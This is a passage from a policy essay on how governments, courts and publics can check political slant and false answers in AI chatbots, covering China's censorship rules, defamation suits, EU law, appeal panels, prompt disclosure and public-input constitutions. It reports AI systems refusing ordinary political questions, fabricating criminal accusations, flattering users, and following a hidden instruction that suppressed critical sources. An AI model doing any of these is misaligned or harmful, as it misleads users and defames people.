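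They are less convincing when they warn that the proposal would penalise Anthropic for sending some users' risky requests to a weaker model. The FTC has said that preventing cyberattacks raises no issue, and Anthropic added this safeguard publicly, after the Trump administration had blocked its Fable 5 model over security concerns.

### China's content rules

In China, the state openly decides which answers are acceptable. Under measures in force since August 2023, providers of generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the country's image. The same article also requires them to make answers more accurate and reliable, which conflicts with those duties when the truth embarrasses the Communist Party.

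A technical standard from 2024 sets numerical tests for the political duty. A provider must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. The provider must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, including some about China's political system and history, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of those. A company therefore can't comply by having its model refuse every question about China.

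*Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* (2026), by Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, measured the effects by putting 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from China and elsewhere. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused roughly a third of them, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused very few. When the Chinese models answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. Censored training text could explain part of the gap, but the gap persisted in English, where models have much more uncensored text to learn from. That points to deliberate training or filters. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

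The Chinese measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't formally govern a model that someone downloads in Nairobi. But a downloaded model keeps what it learned in training. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre is part of a government that is China's rival, but its result agrees with Pan and Xu's.

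Filters are easier to escape. In early 2025, users of DeepSeek's own app saw it begin to answer questions on forbidden subjects and then delete the text. Copies of the model on other companies' servers lacked that filter. Perplexity went further and retrained one of DeepSeek's models to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. These copies don't help people who use DeepSeek's own service, which received about a third of chatbot visits in Russia by Momentic's count.

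American policy is very different from China's. A Chinese provider must pass a security assessment before it offers a chatbot to the public and has no realistic way to challenge the Party's view of history. An American provider needs no permission and can sue. In April 2026 xAI challenged an earlier version of Colorado's law, and 18 days later a federal court temporarily barred the state from enforcing it. The Chinese rules still show that a legal duty to be accurate gives users little protection when the government that enforces it also decides what is true.

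### Rules that don't need an official truth

Some rules would restrain providers without requiring officials to decide who is right about abortion or the 2020 election.

| Rule | What officials have to judge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Set standards for models that agencies buy | Whether a model suits public business | Officials can favour their allies |
| Punish false claims that anyone can check | Whether an advertised test result is true | Vague promises escape |
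| Require providers to publish system prompts | Whether the published text is complete | A slant from training stays hidden |
| Ban answers that the provider itself believes are false | What its staff believed | Investigators would read internal messages, and sincere bias escapes |
| Enforce competition law | Whether a company abused its market power | Cases take years, and rivals may share a slant |
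| Let people sue officials who try to dictate answers | Whether an official applied pressure | Owners keep their own power |

The White House has endorsed a version of the last rule. Its March 2026 policy framework says Americans should be able to seek redress when federal agencies try to censor AI platforms or dictate their output. The FTC's proposal is hard to reconcile with that principle.

Checking specific claims and publishing prompts look like the safest choices, because both involve facts that people of any party can verify. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation think a requirement to publish prompts might survive in court, and cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some openness about them. Inserra and colleagues prefer to teach people to question AI answers, which carries no risk of censorship but requires a lot of effort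 from users who seldom check sources.

None of these rules would guarantee a balanced answer. A provider could make no specific promises, publish an innocuous prompt and train its model to favour one party without breaking any of them, as long as its staff believed what the model said. To stop this, a government would have to judge the content of the answers, and later governments would inherit that power.

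## Can people contest an answer or see how it was made?

People who think a chatbot is spreading a falsehood have also acted on their own, by suing the provider, complaining to privacy regulators or filling in the provider's own forms. These routes have had mixed results even for people a model wrongly described as criminals. They offer almost nothing to someone who objects to an answer about a war or the minimum wage.

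### Suing over a false answer

Defamation law lets people claim damages for false statements that harm their reputation. In an early American case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI because ChatGPT had told a journalist that Walters was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel (2026), the court thought a reasonable reader in the journalist's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because the journalist knew ChatGPT might make things up. That defence is weaker when users trust the model.

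The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. He dropped the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Under a settlement in August 2025, he became an adviser to Meta on political bias in its AI. His lawsuit therefore gave him more say over how a model handles politics than ordinary users have.

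Starbuck's second suit, against Google, is still going. It lists 22 false statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape. As a public figure, Starbuck has to prove that the people responsible at Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. This is hard to prove when a chatbot produced the statements, because no employee wrote them. Walters failed partly because he couldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to expect that particular error.

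Starbuck has a better argument because he says he sent Google's legal department two warnings before any of the 22 statements appeared. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She hadn't seen the warnings and decided only that his account was possible. At trial he will need clear and convincing evidence.

Some of his claims rest on what the chatbot told him. He says it said that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him and that it had a bias Google had deliberately engineered. Adams let both claims stand for now because Delaware's standard is low at this stage. The chatbot's statements are poor evidence, since a model that invents criminal records can just as easily invent an audience figure or an account of its own design.

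Businesses and private individuals usually have less to prove. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google over AI Overviews stating that the state's attorney general had sued the company. Wolf River says that none of the pages Google cited contained this claim, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract because of it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes such evidence of lost business as a considerable strength. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts, where it doesn't appear to have reached a verdict.

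An apology doesn't guarantee a lasting correction. James Keene, a former FBI operative, says Google privately apologised in 2025 after its AI Overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) says his amended complaint alleges that the claim appeared again in an Overview in June 2026. A federal judge had let part of his case proceed in September.

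Claimants have done better in Germany. In May 2026 the Munich regional court (LG München I, 2026) ordered Google to stop associating two publishers with scams, after AI Overviews confused them with unrelated companies. European law protects search engines from some liability for other people's pages, but the court held that an Overview is Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* notes that one Overview began its answer with "Yes". Google told Xpert.Digital that it plans to appeal (*When AI commits character assassination*, 2026).

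American providers may be in a similar position. Section 230, a 1996 law, protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), a discussion with the law professor Eugene Volokh, argues that the law doesn't protect AI-generated text. Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked the court to dismiss Starbuck's case.

### Asking for a correction

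The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a complaint for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it couldn't correct the data, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). Silicon UK's *OpenAI Hit By Austrian Complaint Over ChatGPT ‘False Data’* reported that OpenAI could block the birthday only by blocking everything about him. For someone in public life, being left out of ChatGPT's answers could be worse than a wrong birthday.

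A second complaint concerns ChatGPT's false claim that a Norwegian user had murdered two of his children. noyb asked Norway's regulator to make OpenAI delete the claim and retrain its model. The Irish regulator has since taken the lead, and noyb still lists the complaint as pending 20 months after filing it. Courts may also overturn regulators' decisions. In March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled a €15 million GDPR fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

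Most chatbots also have a thumbs-down button or a form for reporting bad answers. These take seconds to use, but the user normally gets no decision or reasons. The Munich publishers struggled even with lawyers. They wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and Google replied the same day that they had to use an online form. Eight days later, a search still produced much the same text. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. The text eventually changed, and a later version warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

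| Case | What the model allegedly got wrong | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI | An accusation of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | Taking part in the Capitol attack | Dropped after a settlement |
| Starbuck v. Google | Sexual assault and other crimes | Going ahead |
| Wolf River v. Google | A lawsuit by the attorney general | Back in state court |
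| Keene v. Google | A life sentence | Going ahead in part |
| Munich publishers v. Google | Links to scams | Google lost and plans to appeal |
| noyb v. OpenAI (Norway) | The murder of two children | Pending in Ireland |

Everyone in the table is an identifiable person or company, because a defamation claimant has to show that the statement refers to them. Members of a large group usually can't sue over a statement about the group. The GDPR is narrower and protects only natural persons, so LG München I wouldn't apply it even to the publishers. So an economist who thinks ChatGPT is wrong about the minimum wage has no claim, and neither does a refugee who thinks it misdescribes the war she fled. Laws against Holocaust denial cover a few false claims about a people, but it is mostly prosecutors who enforce them.

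Extending a right to accuracy to such subjects wouldn't cover every complaint, because an answer can mislead even when each sentence in it is accurate. Li and colleagues describe a "consensus illusion", in which an answer presents one perspective and gives the false impression that everyone agrees.

### What European law adds

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, above the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to elections, public security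 and fundamental rights, including media pluralism. It must also pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data.

It is less clear whether these duties cover answers that ChatGPT writes without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If it doesn't count as one, two answers to the same question could fall under different rules because the model searched the web for one and relied on its training for the other.

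The designation doesn't give users a right of appeal. The complaint procedures that protect people who post on Facebook apply to online platforms, which the Act treats separately from search engines. A ChatGPT user can tell a regulator that OpenAI has broken the Act, for example by ignoring a risk to elections, but can't demand a ruling on a single answer, such as one about the minimum wage. Google Search and X have had the same risk duties since 2023, so the Act already covered AI Overviews and Grok's replies on X.

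The EU's AI Act applies to chatbots too, but it does little for someone who disputes an answer. Providers must tell people they are talking to an AI, but the Act's accuracy requirements cover only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The Munich Regional Court I noted that the publishers' only remedy under the Act was to complain to a regulator.

### An appeal against one claim

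No leading provider appears to offer an independent way to appeal answers on disputed subjects. To see what an appeal would involve, suppose an association of restaurant owners notices that a chatbot often says, "Research shows that a $15 federal minimum wage would eliminate no jobs." The association thinks this hides a real disagreement among economists.

Users won't appeal an answer they believe, so anyone should be able to appeal it, as long as the model gives it regularly. The provider could check this by asking the question in 20 different wordings, ten times each. If 60 of the 200 answers make the disputed claim, the estimated rate is 30%. The margin of error would be about 6 percentage points if the answers were independent, but it is somewhat wider because answers to the same wording tend to be alike.

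Reviewers would need the whole conversation, not just the question and answer, because one phrase can change the result. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* describes small tests in which researchers asked a model which policy the evidence most strongly supports. In one case, the answer reversed when they said it was for a politician from the other main German party, even though they had repeatedly asked for an evidence-based reply. This didn't happen every time. The record should also include any stored memories about the user, the system prompt, the model's version and settings, and the pages it found. The user would have to agree to share her chat. Reviewers could then ask the question again without her personal details to see whether those had changed the answer.

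The provider's staff could correct obvious errors themselves. For disputes over the minimum wage, the association would want a panel that includes economists who disagree with one another and that the company can't dismiss for an unwelcome ruling. The panel could judge whether the evidence justifies the answer's certainty and whether the answer follows the provider's own rules, without having to decide whether a $15 minimum eliminates jobs. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should give attention in proportion to the evidence, so a flat claim that no jobs would be lost would probably fail. On abortion, the panel could decide only whether the model had broken its rules by taking a side.

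A model may never write the same sentence twice, so withdrawing a sentence, as a newspaper can, may not be enough. The Munich court (LG München I) dealt with this by banning claims. Its order lists eight about one publisher and seven about the other, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google objected that the request didn't specify which search terms it covered, but the court held that the Overviews shown in the application defined the claims well enough. A panel could likewise rule against the claim that research shows no job losses, however the model words it.

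The provider would then have to change the model's behaviour. An instruction in the system prompt would be quickest, but hundreds of rulings would make the prompt unwieldy. A filter could block answers that repeat the discredited claim, but it might also block good answers that mention the claim to correct it. Further training can change the model more thoroughly, but it is slower and may affect other answers. For example, the model might start to say that *every* rise in the minimum wage costs jobs, so the panel should also test related questions.

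To check the correction, the panel could ask the question in wordings the provider hasn't seen. If none of 200 answers repeats the claim, the true rate is probably below 1.5%, which could still mean up to 15,000 wrong answers per million people who ask. If none of 3,000 answers repeats it, the limit falls to about 1,000 per million.

### Too many appeals, or too much authority

A panel couldn't hear every appeal a large provider would receive, but many would concern the same claims, so one ruling could settle thousands. The panel could choose cases by how many people receive the answer and how much harm the answer could do.

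Choosing cases this way would also weaken organised campaigns. If a pressure group sent 50,000 identical complaints about the minimum wage, it would still have raised only one claim, and the provider's own records would show how often the model makes it. A group could instead submit thousands of different claims, so the panel would need to limit how many each organisation can submit. Under this method, though, errors about a small community's history would rarely reach the top of the list. The panel could reserve some places for such cases and pick them by lottery.

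A more serious danger is that the panel becomes an official source of truth. If every provider had to obey the same panel, its mistakes would spread to every chatbot, and a government that wanted to change the answers would know whom to pressure. Separate panels for each provider, with rulings that bind only that provider, would be safer. Each panel could identify claims the evidence doesn't support without dictating a replacement, include dissenting opinions in its rulings, and let the rulings expire after a few years unless it renews them. The restaurant owners might then win against OpenAI and lose against Google, which would frustrate them, but anyone who compared the two rulings would learn that experts disagree.

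### What disclosure would reveal

People can't contest a slant they haven't noticed. Suppose a provider's owner secretly wants his model to favour a $15 minimum wage. He could add a line to the system prompt, reward favourable answers in training, or remove work by economists who criticise the policy from the model's search results. Exposing these methods would require different kinds of disclosure.

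| Disclosure | What it would reveal | What it would miss | Who requires it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rules | A written policy of favouring one side | Training that departs from the rules | EU voluntary code, to the regulator only |
| System prompts with a change log | Tonight's edit and its date | Changes to training or search | EU voluntary code, prompt only and to the regulator only |
| Summary of training data | A large new source | Ratings, and the weight given to each source | EU AI Act and a California law |
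| Sources named in answers | Reliance on a campaign group's website | The economists who were left out | No general law |
| Independent audits | A changed reward, if auditors inspect training records | Brief changes that leave no record | Digital Services Act, for designated services |
| Researcher access | A shift across many users' answers | The motive for it | Digital Services Act, for designated services |

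The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office the system prompts for their most capable models and to describe how those models should behave and which topics they should refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter, and Meta refused. A regulator could use these documents to spot a suspicious instruction, but the code doesn't require the companies to publish them.

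Publishing prompts lets many more people look for problems in them. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's tilt on abortion to a single guideline only because X had released the prompt. But a published copy may be incomplete, as xAI's was in July 2025. A provider could guard against this by publishing a hash of each prompt when it goes live. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one word changes the code. An auditor with access to the company's servers could then check whether the published prompt was the one in use.

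Changes to training are harder to see. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. On the official template, large companies list the top 10% of the web domains they collected, by amount of content. Readers of such a summary might learn that a provider had started to rely on a partisan encyclopedia, but not that it had given raters a new instruction about the minimum wage.

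Links to sources help people who already suspect an error. The Munich publishers could show that Google's Overviews relied on a law firm's post about other companies, and Wolf River could point out that the cited pages didn't mention the supposed lawsuit. Most readers wouldn't have checked, since few people click through from AI answers. Links also can't show what a search left out, and Grok 3's hidden instruction protected Musk and Trump by excluding sources critical of them.

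Auditors can demand internal records that the public never sees. Under the Digital Services Act, OpenAI will have to pay for an audit of ChatGPT at least once a year. The auditors will check whether OpenAI has met its duties under the Act, which sets no standard for political balance. They could find that the owner had altered the reward used to train the model, but only if they looked for it.

Researchers may discover more, because they can choose their own questions. Those approved by regulators can request internal data to study risks such as harm to elections. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine. Other researchers have a right only to data publicly accessible on the service. Such data is useful for studying a social network, but ChatGPT may offer very little of it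 because conversations there are private.

Outsiders can also detect many changes without special access by asking the same questions every week. A researcher would need about 390 answers from before a change and 390 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of one-sided answers from 40% to 50%. These tests cost little, but they have to use the version of the chatbot that the public uses. They would show that the answers had changed but not whether the owner had ordered the change. A lawsuit can sometimes reveal that, because each side may have to hand over internal documents. Starbuck can now ask for such documents in his case against Google.

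When officials rely on a chatbot, the public may need to see their prompts too. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often uses chatbots for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom of information law, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. The British government released seven ChatGPT prompts from its then technology secretary, Peter Kyle, but rejected later, broader requests as "vexatious".

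## Could the public set the defaults, or choose among many models?

Appeals and disclosure let people object after a provider has decided how its model answers. Users could instead hear several views from the start, either from one model or by choosing among many models. The public could also help write the rules behind the default answers.

### Three forms of pluralism in one model

Pluralism means letting several reasonable positions reach users. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a single model to do this. An *Overton pluralistic* model presents every reasonable answer together. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions a society treats as acceptable.) A *steerable* model answers from whatever perspective the user picks. A *distributional* model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

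Suppose 55% of a country's adults want abortion to be legal in only some circumstances, 35% in all circumstances and 10% in none. These figures are invented, though American polls have found a similar split. A user asks an AI model, "Should abortion be legal?"

| Form | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overton | "People disagree because they weigh the moral status of the fetus and a woman's control over her body differently. Many would allow abortion in some circumstances, such as early in pregnancy. Others would always leave the decision to the woman, and some would ban it because they believe a fetus has the same right to life as a child." |
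| Steerable, if the user asks for a Catholic view | "No. Human life deserves protection from conception, so the law should protect a fetus as it protects a child." |
| Distributional | In 55 of 100 conversations, "Yes, in some circumstances." In 35, "Yes, in all circumstances." In 10, "No." |

The distributional model gives each user a single view, drawn at random. Two users who ask it the same question will get different answers 56.5% of the time (1 − 0.55² − 0.35² − 0.10²), and neither will know what the other heard. This is useful for simulating a survey, the kind of use Sorensen and colleagues have in mind, but it is a poor way to advise anyone.

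A model that always gave the most popular answer would have the opposite fault, because 45% of the public would never hear their own view from it. Sorensen and colleagues argue that ordinary post-training pushes models toward this because it fits them to the average preference and treats disagreement as noise.

Steering works only for users who ask for it, and a label can hide disagreement within a group. The Catholic answer in the table gives the Church's teaching, but most American Catholics tell pollsters that abortion should be legal in all or most cases. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad labels can stereotype the people they describe. Someone also has to decide which perspectives a user may pick, since few providers would let a model argue sincerely for Nazism.

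For a question like abortion, the Overton answer is the best default of the three, and OpenAI's rules already call for something close to it. But someone still has to decide which views to include.

### Which views are reasonable?

Sorensen and colleagues call an answer correct if people can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority, across different backgrounds, agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. They suggest a developer could survey the public and include every view above some minimum level of support.

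That minimum can determine which views users hear. The abortion answer includes the case for a complete ban if the minimum is 5%, but not if it is 15%. A 15% minimum would exclude a view held by 10% of American adults, which would be more than 25 million people.

Popularity is also the wrong test for settled facts. Enough Americans believe Donald Trump won the 2020 election for the claim to count as reasonable under the half of the definition based on popularity. A provider would have to check the evidence first and consult public opinion only on questions the evidence didn't settle.

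The other two forms can also produce false answers about the election. If 30% of the population believed that Trump had won, a distributional model would tell 30% of its users that he had. A steerable model could usefully explain the beliefs of people who think the election was stolen, for example to a novelist or a worried relative. But if it remembered a user's politics and answered from that perspective without being asked, it would give her a false answer to a plain question.

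Sorensen and colleagues recognise the danger of false balance and suggest that a model could report how much support or certainty each answer has. Support is different from certainty. The model should report that the evidence on the election is overwhelming, whatever the polls show, but on abortion it can report only how much support each position has.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three forms neglect how values develop in society. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, it treats how common an opinion is as partly a product of power and social position. So a model that matches a survey also reproduces whatever advantages made some opinions common. The paper adds that a model shouldn't present or act on every preference people express. That is sensible, but somebody still has to decide which preferences to exclude.

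The provider currently draws it. Engineering is probably not the main obstacle to doing better. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train even a single small model to present several perspectives. An earlier system needed a separate model for each community and another to merge their answers.

Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, would go further and show users several characters side by side, each with a different outlook. They hope comparing the characters would make people think more than a single polished answer does. But they acknowledge that researchers have mostly judged pluralistic systems by automated scores or expert ratings, not by their effect on users.

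The characters would also normally run on the same model. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI agents assigned political positions drifted back towards the model's own leanings as they debated. A panel of four characters could therefore look more varied than it is.

### Choosing among models

Users who don't trust one company to choose a model's views could turn to other models. Open-weight models are the most common alternative. Their developers publish the weights, so a university or newspaper can run its own copy that nobody else can change. It can also retrain that copy, as Perplexity did to remove Chinese censorship from a DeepSeek model. A small developer needn't write its own rules, because OpenAI put a version of its Model Spec into the public domain (*Sharing the latest Model Spec*).

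But retraining takes skill and money, and a copy keeps the original slant unless someone retrains it. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), many countries face a difficult choice between proprietary American systems and open-weight Chinese ones.

A government could also pay for a model of its own. Schneier on Security's *AI to Aid Democracy*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier, Henry Farrell and Nathan Sanders, compares such a model to a public health insurance plan that competes with private ones. A public model would give citizens an independent source of information and pressure companies to improve. The essay put the cost of the largest models at the time at hundreds of millions of dollars.

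Switzerland has shown that a smaller public model costs much less. In September 2025, two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus with its weights, training data and methods. The larger version has 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per number per token, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ in total. A chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4.4 million hours, which would cost roughly $11 million at $2.50 an hour.

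That estimate leaves out salaries, failed attempts and the cost of answering questions, which grows with every user. A cheap model is also likely to make more mistakes than a leading one, so people who switch to it for independence may get less accurate answers.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee independence either. A publicly owned American model might have to repeat the government's current position on vaccines and autism. Universities or a body like a public broadcaster would be safer owners than a ministry, as long as the government couldn't easily dismiss their managers or cut their funding.

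Partisan models already exist. Gab has Arya, Truth Social has Truth Search, and the conservative news site Townhall lists a "Patriot AI" in its menu. A company can make one cheaply by adding instructions to someone else's model. Arya and Truth Search both leaned left in tests, though, so the instructions don't always work. If they worked reliably, such models would offer a wider range of answers, but mainly to people who already knew which answers they wanted.

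Users could also keep their usual chatbot and add an outside service that filters or checks its answers. NewsGuard's browser extension, which shows ratings of sources, is a simple example. A more ambitious service could send each question to three companies' models and highlight where their answers differ. The providers could block such a service, or break it by accident when they redesign their apps.

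| Remedy | Do people have to change a default? | Who pays? | Could users just choose agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | Yes, unless an app they already use runs one | Whoever runs or retrains the copy | Yes, if an app maker retrains one to please its customers |
| Public models | Yes, unless schools or public offices adopt one | Taxpayers | Less likely, if funding doesn't depend on popularity |
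| Partisan models | Yes, but supporters may seek them out | Subscribers, advertisers or donors | Very likely |
| Outside filters | Yes | Users, or a charity | Yes, by picking a friendly filter |

Defaults are probably the biggest obstacle to all four. According to documents from the US antitrust case, Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to remain the default search engine in the Safari browser, even though users can change the setting in seconds. If one in ten of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users picked a different viewpoint or filter, almost 1.1 billion would still get OpenAI's default.

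New models would also have to become very popular to reduce concentration much. If a public model had won 5% of users in May 2026, taking them from every assistant in proportion to its share, the concentration index would have fallen from about 3,060 to about 2,800. But even a small rival would give journalists another set of answers to compare.

The evidence about flattery is mixed. Americans in Westwood and colleagues' study preferred neutral answers, but Ghosh and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted and preferred chatbots that validated them too readily. Both findings can be true, since someone may dislike an answer that sounds partisan and still enjoy being told that her reasoning is excellent.

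*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that people's stated preferences diverge so much that a single aligned model rests on "an illusion of consensus". It suggests that providers might personalise answers. That makes sense for tone, length and perhaps moral outlook. But if providers also personalised the facts, people who deny an election result could choose a model that agrees with them.

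### What 1,002 Americans told Anthropic

Most people will keep the default, so it matters who writes it. Bolt's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive admits "no one" elected him but argues that voters shouldn't decide AI's future. But his company had tried a form of public input in 2023.

Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants voted on short statements and could then add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense and statements that training couldn't put into effect,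 such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

Software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other, and only statements that met a cut-off of 0.723 were kept. Suppose the larger group contains two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of that group and 70% of the smaller one agree with a statement. The statement has the support of 87% of all participants, but it fails because its score is only 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.665.

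This is a form of bridging, and it protects a minority only if the software recognises that minority as a group. If a tenth of the participants reject a statement and are spread evenly across both groups, the statement can still score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and pass. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the process involves a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose also govern everyone else.

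The scoring also tends to exclude the most disputed subjects. A statement that abortion should be legal, or that it should be illegal, would probably have failed. A rule about how to answer can pass, such as "Choose the response that is as unbiased and objective as possible, regardless of topic". Such rules may be the more useful kind of public input, because people who disagree about abortion can still agree on how a model should discuss it.

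The researchers kept enough statements to yield 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution at the time. The two documents shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. They did equally well on language and math tests, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. Its political lean was about the same, but it more often declined to give political opinions. Yet when asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence for the landing, while the other model refused to answer.

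OpenAI's rules now require something close to plain verdicts on settled facts and restraint on political opinions. But the moon landing is one example, from prompts that the researchers wrote to bring out differences. They did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the company added one principle from it, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic added only one partly because the two documents already had much in common. But the public's greater emphasis on impartiality was one of the largest differences, and Anthropic reported no new principle on it. For its 2026 constitution, the company consulted outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What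 Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*.

### OpenAI's survey

Also in 2023, OpenAI began giving grants for experiments in democratic input. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the difficulties these experiments faced, including shifting public opinion, biased selection of participants and combining views on polarising issues. It concludes that such efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted".

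The company's 2025 project was more closely tied to its products. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec and compared the two rankings.

People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

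The 80% figure is weaker evidence about the Model Spec than it seems. The model that applied the rules had learned from human preferences, as OpenAI acknowledges, so it might have agreed with people fairly often under different rules. OpenAI also chose the prompts and wrote most of the answers with its own models. Participants could rank only the answers they were given, so one who thought that all four answers about a war left out the main point could say so only in her comments.

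Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company revised its guidance on political content written for a broad audience. It didn't adopt proposals on erotica or on political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about tailored content, because participants judged single answers and had no cause to think about mass persuasion. But the company didn't ask them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

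OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy. The public therefore has the least influence over the rules at the top, which nobody can override in a conversation.

### Larger consultations

The Collective Intelligence Project has since expanded beyond the United States. Its Global Dialogues pilot involved 1,200 people in 68 countries, for a fraction of the $1 million to $2 million cost of an in-person deliberative poll. In 2025 it ran six dialogues with more than 10,000 participants, according to its *Democracy and AI*. Participants wanted transparency, explanations and a way to challenge AI decisions. But 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives, so asking the public won't necessarily reduce the authority of AI models.

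In a separate exercise, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives discussed what political bias in an AI model means, and produced 400 test prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. The organisation reports more than 70% consensus across the political groups. People who agree that a model should be neutral may still disagree about whether a given answer is neutral, but criteria from all three groups are harder to dismiss as partisan than criteria from a company's own staff.

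The dialogues' effects are harder to determine. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the results, and that its tests influenced how labs tuned their models, but it doesn't identify any answer that changed. It also lists OpenAI and Anthropic as partners, which helps it reach the people who train models but gives it a reason to describe those companies favorably.

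### AI as mediator and delegate

AI can make consultations cheaper by summarising what people say. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Google DeepMind trained a model to write statements that a divided group could accept. The model drafted a statement from the participants' opinions and revised it after their criticism. The 5,734 participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and rated them clearer and less biased.

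If providers used such statements to set their models' defaults, people would have a strong reason to manipulate the statements. In the thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) found that participants could distort an AI-written consensus through the text they submitted, though their success depended on how opinion was divided. Gudiño-Rosero also tested defences. As a further simple defence, an organiser could publish the submissions and let participants vote on the final text.

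In a 2026 exercise, Anthis and colleagues, from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, had AI agents take part on people's behalf. They asked 746 people to help divide a budget among AI safety priorities in three ways. In the first, the participant joined a discussion with four AI agents. In the second, an agent interviewed the participant and then spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

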